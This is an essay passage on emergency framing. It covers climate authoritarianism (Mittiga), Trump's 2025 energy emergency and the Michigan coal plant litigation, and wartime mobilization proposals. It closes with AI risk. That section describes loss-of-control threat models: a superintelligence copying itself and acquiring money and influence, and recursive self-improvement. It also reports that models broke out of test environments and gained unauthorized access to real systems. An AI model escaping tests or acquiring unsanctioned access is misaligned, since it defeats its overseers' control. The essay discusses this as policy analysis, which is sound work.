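The political theorist Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, makes a more careful case. He distinguishes two standards that a government has to meet. "Foundational legitimacy" requires it to keep its citizens safe, now and in future, which includes their access to food, water and shelter. "Contingent legitimacy" requires it to use power in ways that people find acceptable. Today that usually means democracy and individual rights, but in earlier centuries it could mean having the right ancestors or the right religion. The argument then runs as follows:

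1. A government that can't or won't keep its citizens safe is not legitimate, whatever its other virtues.
2. In normal times a legitimate government must also respect democracy and rights, but these standards change with circumstances.
3. In a grave emergency, democratic procedures or rights may block the action that safety requires.
4. Safety then comes first, because nobody can enjoy democracy or rights for long in a society that has collapsed.
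5. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.
6. If democracy and rights prevent an adequate response to it, legitimacy may therefore require a more authoritarian government.

Mittiga says such a government might, for example, restrict meat, censor climate denial, bar candidates with financial ties to polluting industries, and overturn referendums that reject carbon taxes. But he says the measures must be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed, and that China's climate policies would not by themselves make its government legitimate. He presents the whole argument as a warning to act before the choice arises.

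The third premise relies on Covid-19, when democracies closed businesses and kept people at home. But many of those restrictions came from elected parliaments, and courts could review them. Stacey cites the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, who holds that a quarantine needs the same public justification as any other law. On that view, a quarantine is not an exception to the rule of law. Parliaments could pass much of Mittiga's list in the same way. A parliament that taxed or rationed meat would still answer to voters at the next election. The authoritarian conclusion is needed only to justify measures that override voters, such as cancelling a referendum result.

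The fourth premise moves from "safety is necessary for democracy" to "safety outweighs democracy". Those are different claims, since people risk their lives for things they couldn't enjoy if they were dead. Mittiga argues that Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death, was rejecting authoritarian power in normal conditions. Yet Henry spoke in March 1775, less than a month before war broke out. The premise is most convincing when the alternative is total collapse. But climate damage mostly comes in increments, and a slightly lower risk of flooding would hardly justify giving up elections.

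Other critics dispute whether authoritarian government would work. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* adopts Mittiga's terms but reaches the opposite conclusion, that Western states have failed on the climate because they are not democratic enough. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) also rejects authoritarianism, but argues that the type of regime is not the main constraint, because interests that profit from carbon can capture both autocracies and democracies. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that autocracies differ widely, depending on their fossil fuel wealth and how far other institutions constrain the ruler. A country that gave up democracy for the sake of the climate therefore could not be sure which kind of autocracy it would get.

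Mittiga's condition that the measures must be likely to succeed also means that the argument for forcing through emission cuts could apply only to the very largest emitters, or to a group of countries acting together. The world is warming by about 0.2°C per decade. If an authoritarian government cut a country's emissions from 1 per cent of the world's total to zero overnight, it would slow that warming by roughly 0.002°C per decade. The country's citizens would lose their vote without becoming noticeably safer. The argument applies more widely to protecting people from floods, fires and famines that have already begun, but most governments already have limited emergency powers for this under ordinary statutes.

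Mittiga also has to say who decides that the emergency has begun. He points out that nearly every government already has provisions for emergency rule, which usually give that decision to the executive. These provisions do not ensure that a president will use them to protect the climate rather than harm it.

### An emergency declared from below

Schmitt and Mittiga both focus mainly on emergencies that a government declares. Albert starts instead with movements that declare one against a government's wishes. He borrows the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas's idea of a "politics of the extraordinary", a period when large numbers of organized citizens step outside routine politics and change its basic rules. Extinction Rebellion fits this description in one respect, because along with a declaration it demanded a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people who would decide how to cut emissions.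 On this account, an emergency can bring people into politics as well as shut them out.

Albert thinks this would take three things at once: worsening climate disasters, an energy crisis that hurts voters in rich countries, and movements strong enough to organize general strikes. He calls that an unlikely best case and concedes that difficult choices would remain even then. Residents already resist wind and solar farms in Europe and the United States. A government could override them to build quickly, or listen to them and build more slowly. The programme would also have to survive several elections. If the opposition promised to scrap it, a democratically elected government might be tempted to weaken the courts or the electoral system to save it. Albert gives Venezuela as an example of elected leaders consolidating power this way.

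Albert shows that an emergency need not lead to authoritarian rule, but not that the democratic outcome is likely. What governments have done after climate emergency declarations is better evidence, at least for the period so far. Stacey examined 16 declarations, most of them issued in 2019 or 2020, and found that none had led a government to invoke exceptional measures. Governments relied on plans, spending, education and ordinary legislation, and some did very little.

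| Place | What followed the declaration |
|---|---|
| Scotland | Parliament wrote a target of net zero by 2045 into law, and a citizens' assembly made recommendations |
| Canada | Parliament passed a net zero law two years later that does not mention the emergency |
| Vancouver | The city set out to create a carbon budget and passed zero-emission rules for new homes |
| Toronto | The city planned deep cuts to the budget for carrying out its response |
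| New Zealand | The prime minister chaired a new group of ministers on the climate, but Stacey found no specific measures |

Opposite fears came up in the New Zealand debate. One opposition member said the declaration would license the government to tell people which car to drive and how many flights to take. Another, who was much closer to the truth, said the declaration used the drama of the word "emergency" but had "zero practical effect".

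Stacey did notice smaller signs of the habits that worry constitutional lawyers. New ministerial committees and technical carbon accounts moved some decisions out of public view, and activists were shut out of the Welsh parliament, perhaps by mistake, while it debated the emergency. But several governments created new ways for the public to take part, including a youth panel in Yukon and a working group in Vancouver that reviews climate policy for fairness. All 16 declarations came from stable democracies with independent courts, so they are weak evidence about countries where a ruler is already looking for an excuse to suspend democracy.

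### Does climate threat make people more authoritarian?

A government would find it easier to suspend democracy if fear of climate change made people more willing to obey. Immo Fritsche and colleagues tested part of this idea in three studies in Germany and Britain, reported in *Global Warming Is Breeding Social Conflict* (2012). Participants reminded of the harm that climate change could do to their country judged groups such as criminals more harshly and expressed more authoritarian attitudes in general.

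Psychologists use "authoritarian attitudes" to mean deference to authority, attachment to convention and hostility towards people who break the rules. Someone can score higher on all of these and still oppose cancelling an election. They also might not favour tougher climate policy, and could just as easily demand longer sentences for protesters who block roads. The studies also used reminders of harm rather than the word "emergency", and in larger experiments that word has had almost no effect on attitudes.

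In *Closing Ranks* (2018), Markus Barth, Fritsche and colleagues reported that climate threat can make people conform more closely to the norms of their own group. If that is the main mechanism, the political effect depends on what those norms are. People whose friends and neighbours value free elections might defend elections more firmly when they feel threatened. The research as a whole gives a reason to watch how people respond to climate threat, but it is far from showing that climate alarm creates support for dictatorship.

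### The energy emergency of 2025

The clearest recent use of emergency powers in this field was the opposite of what Lovelock or Mittiga had in mind. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump declared a "national energy emergency". In the order, he blamed high energy prices on inadequate supply and called them an "active threat to the American people". He told federal agencies to find every lawful emergency power that could speed up energy projects. The order defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, nuclear power, hydropower and some other sources, but not wind, solar or electricity storage.

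Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*, explains that the National Emergencies Act puts few limits on a president who wants to declare an emergency. The Act does not define an emergency, require any findings or provide for court review. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision, so in practice Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. The Act itself grants no specific powers, but a declaration can activate some of about 150 provisions in other laws, many of which have their own conditions.

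The case of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan shows that those conditions matter. The plant was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner had spent years planning replacements, and according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), state regulators and the regional grid operator had both approved them. Eight days before the closure, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open for 90 days because of an electricity shortage. It used a section of the Federal Power Act that doesn't depend on a presidential declaration, although its orders cited Trump's. The department renewed the order each time it expired, and by the end of 2025 it had also stopped four other coal plants and an oil and gas plant from closing.

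On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down a Department of Energy order keeping Michigan's Campbell coal plant open. The unanimous opinion described the department's emergency power as "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The judges said that the department may use it only when the need is immediate and the states responsible for the electricity supply cannot deal with the problem themselves. They also warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

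The department replied that its orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives during the previous winter's storms, when the Campbell plant supplied more than 650 megawatts every day for 12 days. That output doesn't show that there would have been blackouts without the plant, because its owner had arranged to replace more power than it produced.

The ruling did not close the plant. The order it struck down had expired months earlier, and the department issued a seventh in November. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, puts the owner's spending on keeping the plant open at more than $300 million. Congress limited each use of the power to 90 days, but seven consecutive orders add up to 21 months. This is close to Agamben's description of a pocket of exceptional power that persists inside a working legal system. According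 to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, a coalition led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling constrains the department "at a hard moment for the grid".

Other agencies have used the declaration to shorten environmental reviews. The Department of the Interior adopted emergency procedures in April 2025 and applied them to uranium mining, oil transport and coal. The following month, 15 states sued over emergency permits from the Army Corps of Engineers, which approves building in rivers and wetlands. The Washington State Attorney General's Office says agencies had previously used such procedures only for real disasters such as hurricanes and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In a brief from the Nebraska Attorney General's Office, states opposing the suit answer that electricity demand is rising and the president was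 right to strengthen the grid.

The states' suit shows how hard it is to challenge a declaration itself. The government argues in *Government* (Mealey's, 2026) that the states have no right to sue because they are challenging policy documents that don't injure anyone by themselves. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* reports that the judge weighing that argument noted the difficulty of reviewing "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions". If the government is right, opponents may have to challenge the decisions one at a time, as Michigan did.

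In April 2026 Trump relied on the same declaration again. The Fiscal Times' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Fund Energy Projects* (2026) describes five memoranda in which he used a Cold War law to direct money to coal, petroleum, natural gas and the electricity grid. By then the war with Iran had sharply raised fuel prices, so there was a real shock to respond to, but the legal emergency had already been in place for 15 months.

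The evidence that Donald Trump took the word "emergency" from climate campaigners is weak. The National Emergencies Act dates from 1976, and presidents of both parties had declared dozens of emergencies under it before most people had heard of a climate emergency. Campaigners also pressed Joe Biden to declare a climate emergency under the Act. He never formally did, but Trump still declared emergencies after Biden left office.

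The case weakens any argument that relies on a wise executive to recognize the real emergency. A climate declaration under that Act would have used the same loose definition, and the next president could have ended it on their first day in office. The protection in Michigan came from a narrower statute that judges could enforce. If courts read other emergency laws as narrowly, a president who invoked them for the climate would also have to show an immediate need that ordinary government could not meet, which is hard for a thirty-year programme.

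## Calls for a Second World War-style mobilization

Many campaigners want a wartime-style mobilization, in which the state redirects a large share of the economy to one goal, as in the Second World War. They think a democracy can do this because the United States and Britain transformed their economies in the 1940s without abolishing their legislatures. Calls for mobilization predate the climate emergency declarations. According to *Climate Change Is Not World War* (2019), environmental groups wrote to the presidents of the United States and China in 2011 to demand "wartime-like mobilization".

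### Four proposals

Randers and Gilding (2010), in *The one degree war plan*, would have governments halve the world's greenhouse gas emissions in five years and reach net zero in year 20. They would then remove six billion tonnes a year for the rest of the century, to bring warming back below 1°C. During the five-year "climate war", governments would:

- close 1,000 of the dirtiest coal plants and fit equipment to capture carbon at another 1,000
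- ration electricity and fossil fuel for cars, and ground half the world's aircraft
- put a wind turbine or solar plant in every town of 1,000 people or more
- tax carbon dioxide at $20 a tonne in the first year, rising to $100 in the fifth

A "climate war command" run by the participating countries would distribute the money and impose tariffs on countries that refused the tax. Half the revenue would go to everyone on Earth in equal payments, which Randers and Gilding put at $45 a year at first and $225 by year five. The second figure is inconsistent with their own revenue estimate of $1.9 trillion for year five, half of which, shared among eight billion people, is about $120 each. They seem to have multiplied the payment by five along with the tax rate, without allowing for the fall in emissions.

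Randers and Gilding predicted that the public would demand such a plan before 2020, and chose 2018 as a provisional start date. The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion began in 2018, but no government introduced rationing.

Margaret Klein Salamon, who trained as a psychologist, is more concerned with how people come to accept such a plan. Her *Leading the Public into Emergency Mode* contrasts two ways of functioning. In normal mode, people divide their attention among many priorities and save resources for later. In emergency mode, they make one problem their top priority, devote huge resources to it and take pride in contributing. She argues that emergency mode differs from panic and that people can enter it only if they know what to do, which is why having one phone number for every emergency helps. She wants the US government to plan the transition, invest heavily, impose economic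 controls and cool the planet below its present temperature.

Bill McKibben, who co-founded the campaign group 350.org, is the best-known advocate of such a mobilization. In *A World at War*, McKibben (2016) insists that climate change is literally a world war. He relies on an engineer's estimate that the United States needs 295 large solar factories, plus a similar effort for wind turbines. He also lists steps a president could take without Congress, such as ending drilling and mining on public land and ordering federal agencies to buy only green power and plug-in cars.

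Seth Klein's book *A Good War* (2020) applies the model to Canada, which set up 28 state-owned companies during the war to make or manage vital supplies. Klein wants new public companies to mass-produce equipment such as heat pumps and electric buses. He also wants governments to spend whatever the task requires, replace voluntary incentives with legal requirements, and pay for new jobs in regions that depend on oil and gas.

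### The wartime economies

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Military share of the economy | 1.6% in 1940, 37% in 1945 | About 7% in 1938, over half from 1941 to 1944 |
| Halt to civilian car production | February 1942 to mid-1945 | Largely from 1940 to 1945 |
| Petrol rationing | 1942 to 1945 | 1939 to 1950 |
| Food rationing | 1942 to 1947 | 1940 to 1954 |
| Highest income tax rate | 94% in 1944 | 97.5%, with a standard rate of 50% |

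Both governments also controlled prices, and Britain conscripted women as well as men. In the United States, the government paid for much of the new industry. McKibben reports that the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, spent $9 billion on 2,300 projects between 1940 and 1945 and leased the factories to private firms. President Roosevelt seized many of the companies that refused to take direction.

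Americans gave up less than these figures suggest. Randers and Gilding note that the US economy grew by 75 per cent over the same years. If output was 100 in 1940, the military took 1.6 and left 98.4 for everything else. By 1945 output was 175 and the military took 37 per cent, or about 65, which left 110. The country could arm itself without shrinking the rest of the economy because it began with millions of people out of work. Britain had less slack, and civilian consumption fell. A rich country with low unemployment would probably fare more like Britain.

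Advocates sometimes overstate the wartime record. Salamon writes that Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft in two years and that industry had made 229,600 by 1944. He actually asked for 60,000 in 1942 and another 125,000 in 1943. Factories made about 134,000 in those two years, a remarkable number but well short of the 185,000 he wanted. McKibben says that a Ford plant in Michigan was producing a bomber every hour within months of going up in 1941, but it did not reach that rate until 1944. A crash programme to build solar factories might face similar delays, and Randers and Gilding allow only five years for their whole first phase.

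### Where the model fits

In *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?*, Delina and Diesendorf (2013) compared wartime changes in several countries with what a rapid energy transition would require. They were drafting a contingency plan for governments that decide to act after a sudden climate disaster. They found that wartime mobilisation offered useful lessons about finance and labour but had severe limitations as a model because wartime governments had bypassed democratic processes.

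Masaryk University's *War mobilisation against climate change* identifies direct taxation and public borrowing as the financial lessons of wartime mobilization. Neither requires emergency powers. A parliament can, under ordinary law, sell bonds to pay for a power grid, and train electricians to build it.

Diesendorf's summary of the research, quoted in Climate Emergency Declaration's *Laurence Delina*, explains why the rest of the wartime model is harder to copy. Governments are unlikely to use extraordinary powers without the support of a large majority. They can almost count on that support in a defensive war, but not for climate action in a country where powerful industries profit from fossil fuels. Those industries, and people sincerely worried about climate change, may instead press for sea walls or geoengineering.

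### Five objections

Climate change has no visible enemy. McKibben calls the laws of physics the enemy but also attacks Exxon and cautious Democrats. The Breakthrough Institute's *A Climate Movement at War* criticizes this as incoherent. *In the War Against Climate Change, Physics Isn’t the Enemy*, a more sympathetic critique published by In These Times, names corporations and the far right as the enemy instead. This gives campaigners someone to oppose, but domestic enemies can't unite a country the way a foreign one can.

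McKibben replies that Roosevelt began preparing 18 months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and that American shipyards and factories had already built the ships and planes that won the Battle of Midway. This shows that a government can start before an attack, but by mid-1940 Germany had conquered France, so Congress could see what it was arming against. McKibben also concedes that Roosevelt could have done only so much without Pearl Harbor. Climate planners do have one advantage over wartime planners, because they face no enemy who can change strategy in response to a published plan.

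A climate mobilization also has no victory day. McKibben accepts that total victory is already impossible. Randers and Gilding instead offer milestones that anyone can check, such as halving emissions and reaching zero. These measure progress well, but reaching them would not let people stop the effort, as victory did. American carmakers went back to making cars in 1945, but if airlines put their grounded planes back in the air after year five, emissions would rise again unless the planes had clean fuel by then.

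A national government can't command the rest of the world. The United States emits about 13 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so if it alone halved its emissions, the world total would fall by only 6 or 7 per cent. Randers and Gilding answer that China, the United States and the European Union produce half of all greenhouse gas emissions, or 67 per cent with Russia, India, Japan and Brazil. A "Coalition of the Cooling" could then use tariffs to bring in other countries. The tariffs are realistic, since the European Union began applying a carbon charge to some imports in 2026, but the coalition is much less so because it needs rival powers to accept a joint command without a common enemy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Bold and Fair Climate Mobilization Looks Different from WWII* adds that weaker countries have reason to fear unfair burdens, noting that the Allies supported French colonial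 rule after their victory in North Africa.

Public consent may also run out. The Breakthrough Institute's critique of McKibben notes that the American war economy lasted four or five years, while a climate mobilization would have to last decades. Climate Code Red (2013), a campaign blog, reconstructs a sceptic's version of this argument that is harder to answer. On this view, people will make wartime sacrifices only when they face losses like those of a war, but by the time climate damage is that severe, the heat stored in the oceans will have made it too late to prevent much of the harm.

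Salamon replies that people can live through "long emergencies", such as cancer or a war, for years if they also make time for rest and relationships. Randers and Gilding limit the harshest phase to five years. Britain's experience partly supports both sides. Rationing lasted 14 years, nine of them after the war in Europe had ended, so people can put up with controls for much longer than the American example suggests. But the British grew resentful, and the Conservatives returned to power in 1951 after campaigning against controls, although Labour won more votes. Even 14 years is less than the 20 that Randers and Gilding allow for reaching net zero.

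The last objection is that mobilization in the 1940s mainly built new industry, while climate policy also has to close old industry for good. McKibben cites an estimate that governments and companies have spent $20 trillion on fossil fuel infrastructure. The best wartime precedent for closing an industry is the halt to car production, but it lasted only about three and a half years. Unlike a coal company, the carmakers also had a guaranteed customer for other products, such as tanks and aircraft engines, and millions of people waiting to buy cars afterwards.

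Advocates reply that governments can compensate the losers. McKibben cites a study finding that retraining every American coal worker for the solar industry could cost as little as $181 million, and Randers and Gilding would redirect fossil fuel subsidies to people who lose their jobs. Such help could win over many workers, but it would do little for shareholders or for towns that depend on a mine. This objection and the one about national command deserve the most weight, because money and better planning would not be enough to overcome either.

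### Does the language of war persuade people?

Calling climate policy a war might help even if governments don't run it like one. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had Americans read a short invented news article about cutting emissions. The article described the effort as a war, a race or simply an issue, and gave either a near target date (2025) or a distant one (2115). The study had 3,000 participants, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*.

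People who read about climate change described as a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about it as a race, and were more willing to change their own habits. The target date made no difference to these results. People who read the plain version tended to fall in between, so a campaigner who switches from plain language to war language should expect a smaller gain than the difference between war and race suggests.

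The versions also differed in more than their metaphor. In the two reprinted in *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025), the plain text mentions the "use" of natural resources where the war text mentions their "destruction", so some of the effect may come from a more alarming description.

Gaele and colleagues made the war text more frightening and tested it on 63 Democrats and 63 Republicans. Average support for climate action, on a scale from 7 to 42, rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among people who read it and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among people who read a plain text. Support rose significantly only among Democrats, while fear rose significantly only among Republicans. These tiny changes in small groups give little reason to expect that war language would win over conservatives.

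*Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena* (Hinić, 2023), a master's thesis from Croatia, found no significant effect of war language among 310 people, and no effect of setting a 10-year deadline instead of a 100-year one. A sample of that size can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so the study could have missed an effect like the original American one, which Hinić describes as small. Participants rated the urgency above 4 out of 5 on average whichever text they read, which left little room for an increase.

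War language may therefore raise concern slightly, but the evidence is thin. Flusberg and Thibodeau acknowledge in *Why is Mother Earth on Life Support?* (2023) that few large, replicable experiments on environmental metaphors exist. Willingness to change one's own habits is also very different from accepting rationing or state control of factories.

### Solar panels and batteries without a war

McKibben wanted the United States to build its own solar factories before other countries dominated the industry. The Breakthrough Institute asked why a country facing such a grave threat wouldn't just import panels from China. Most of the world has since done so. By 2024 Chinese factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, over three times what McKibben's 295 plants would have made.

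Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper without any government putting its economy on a war footing. Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, and China gave its fiercely competing manufacturers cheap loans and land. Panel prices fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Battery prices fell by a similar proportion while electric car sales grew, and by 2024 about half the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. This history counts against the claim that only wartime command can build clean industry on a large scale, but it supports the narrower lesson that Delina and Diesendorf drew about public finance.

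Advocates of mobilization can answer that solar panels took too long to become cheap. Their price has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11 per cent of what it was. If governments had bought panels on a wartime scale in the 1990s, those doublings would have come sooner. But governments would also have paid the early, high prices for far more panels. Some of the improvements also depended on research that extra orders might not have sped up much.

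The United States is still adding clean power too slowly by McKibben's standard. His engineer calculated that the country needed 6,448 gigawatts of clean power by 2050, an average of 184 a year. It installed 16 gigawatts in 2015 and about 55 in 2024, more than three times as much but still less than a third of that average.

Cheap solar panels don't automatically close coal plants, and world coal use reached a record in 2024. But Britain, which generated about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012, closed its last coal power station in September 2024. It used a carbon price, pollution rules, subsidies for renewable power and a closure date announced years ahead, all under ordinary law. Britain had plenty of gas plants to fall back on and few coal miners left, so countries such as India would find this harder. The phase-out also took 12 years, while Randers and Gilding wanted the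 world to close 1,000 coal plants in five years.

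## How AI risk came to be called an emergency, and how it differs from climate change

In 2026, ten years after Darebin declared a climate emergency, scientists and politicians began to call artificial intelligence an emergency too. They have two main dangers in mind. One is catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do enormous harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system causes such harm without anyone intending it.

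Loss of control is possible because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it, adjusting it automatically until it scores well on many examples and tasks, and they have no reliable way to check what goals the finished model will act on. A weak system with an odd goal is a nuisance, since people can switch it off. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, could cause a disaster because it might copy itself onto other computers and acquire money and influence before anyone noticed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes a related worry, recursive self-improvement, in which AI automatically improves its own abilities. This could turn a weak system into a dangerous one very quickly. Misuse and loss of control could both be existential risks, meaning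 risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### From an open letter to a "national emergency"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, used an open letter to ask AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text used the word "emergency", but the letter fits the emergency frame because its signatories wanted immediate and exceptional action. The statement called for no particular action, which made it easier for the heads of competing companies to sign.

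*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, left no room for that kind of agreement. It argues that nobody can win a race to build a superintelligence, because any company that builds one with methods like today's will lose control of it, however careful the company is. The book therefore calls on governments to ban the attempt worldwide.

The largest surge of attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone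 within a decade above 10 per cent. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison explains why the figure alarmed people, but Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, whereas an airline can count crashes per million flights.

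Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was any better than earlier ones. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view that spring, so people were ready to hear it. An "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true, may also have contributed. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents were a better reason to take the warning seriously than the number of views.

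The word "emergency" came into wider use within days. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society signed a letter urging it to declare the pace of AI development an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The signatories, all mathematicians, wrote in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. That matters because some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports this view but considers it reckless to rely on. However, the mathematicians know most about how fast AI is improving at mathematics, which is only indirect evidence about whether people can control it.

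On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech, like most climate declarations, changed no law. Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but his bill had not moved since it went to committee in September. He expected to be called alarmist and replied that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

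Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that four nonprofits sued five companies in November to block further development of the most advanced models, relying on California's ordinary law against unfair business practices. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that the plaintiffs cite the companies' own statements that their technology might destroy humanity. Climate campaigners faced an oil industry that spent years casting doubt on the problem, whereas AI executives have supplied some of the evidence now used against them.

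### The case for calm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades, and they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people use it for. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons. They argue that people can meanwhile keep control by familiar means, such as audits and limits on what a system may access. They want governments to make society more resilient to shocks, and they oppose restricting who may develop AI because that would concentrate power.

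This argument doesn't account for the breakouts of summer 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both companies then responded as a normal industry does after an accident, by pausing some evaluations and adding monitoring.

### Lessons that writers take from climate change

The most detailed comparison is *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change. One of its lessons is that campaigners presented 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, then had to rebuild their message when warming passed that level in 2024. The essay finds a similar fixation in debates about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and recommends preparations that make sense in every scenario.

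Another lesson is that treating climate adaptation as surrender left it underfunded for decades. Many of the climate activists interviewed regarded adaptation as defeatist, which supports this lesson. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, argue that preventing dangerous AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, so societies also need to reduce the damage it could do.

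The essay is less reliable about the effects of fear. It claims that constant doomsday messages produced denial and helplessness, but experiments on climate messages have not shown that alarm makes the general public fatalistic. Its advice to talk about everyday concerns has better support. In a survey by Anthropic, 64 per cent of people were worried about job loss and only 27 per cent about rogue AI. Giella cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. These findings are compatible, because someone may think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about losing a job.

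The essay also expresses regret for dismissing China, which once resisted binding climate targets and now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The parallel with AI is weak because China can sell solar panels at a profit, while a country that holds back on AI has nothing comparable to sell.

The essay also doesn't expect a crisis to bring change without a movement that keeps up the pressure. After the summer's breakouts, some people replied that the companies had deliberately switched off the guardrails for a test, and news coverage turned to other subjects. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

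Writers disagree about what kind of movement to build. In 2023, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommended a patient campaign with hopeful messages and small early victories. That same year, the writer Erik Hoel drew the opposite lesson, arguing that climate activists succeed through "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Hoel alongside several doubters. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, fears that a broad movement would promote misguided proposals. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, wants a mass movement but worries that it could become as partisan as climate change.

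Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, thinks climate groups are united because they all want to limit warming. Screenwriters, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about extinction share no such aim. Yet if Lichtenberg is right, the protests against data centres helped prepare the public for Coxon's warning without any formal alliance. The first political reactions also came from both parties, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

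### The two problems side by side

| | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the worst harm | Decades to centuries | Disputed: a few years, decades or never |
| Who causes it | Billions of emitters in nearly 200 countries | A handful of leading companies, and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter |
| Scientific agreement | Very strong on the cause, with ranges for the effects | Experts disagree about how serious the main danger is |
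| Visible damage | Heatwaves, floods and a measured rise in temperature | Cyberattacks and models that broke out of tests, but no catastrophe |
| Benefits forgone by acting | Fairly small where clean energy does the same work | Possibly large, including new medicines |
| Degrees or threshold | Mostly by degrees, with some thresholds | By degrees for fraud and job loss, but possibly at a threshold for loss of control |

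The first row matters most for the word "emergency" because it determines urgency, which Lenton and colleagues define as the time needed to respond divided by the time left. For AI, the time left depends on an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. If the outcome to prevent is a superintelligence that nobody can control, a short timeline might leave three years and a long one 30. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the urgency depends on the forecast.

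| Response | Time needed | Urgency if 3 years are left | Urgency if 30 years are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing law | 1 year | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Treaty with inspections | 6 years | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Proven method for controlling superintelligence | 15 years | 5.0 | 0.5 |

On the short timeline, a treaty begun today would arrive three years too late, and only the licensing law would be ready in time. On the long one, diplomats could spend a decade preparing and still finish the treaty in time. The 2023 recommendation of a patient campaign was based on the assumption that the really serious risks would come in the "middle and long run", so such a campaign makes sense on the long timeline but is far too slow for the short one.

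Averaging the two forecasts would be a mistake. Someone who thinks them equally likely expects 16.5 years, which gives the treaty an urgency of only 0.36, but there is still a one-in-two chance that the treaty comes too late. With AI, people can also change the time left, which the engineers facing the asteroid could not do. A four-year pause in development would extend three years to seven and lower the treaty's urgency to 0.86.

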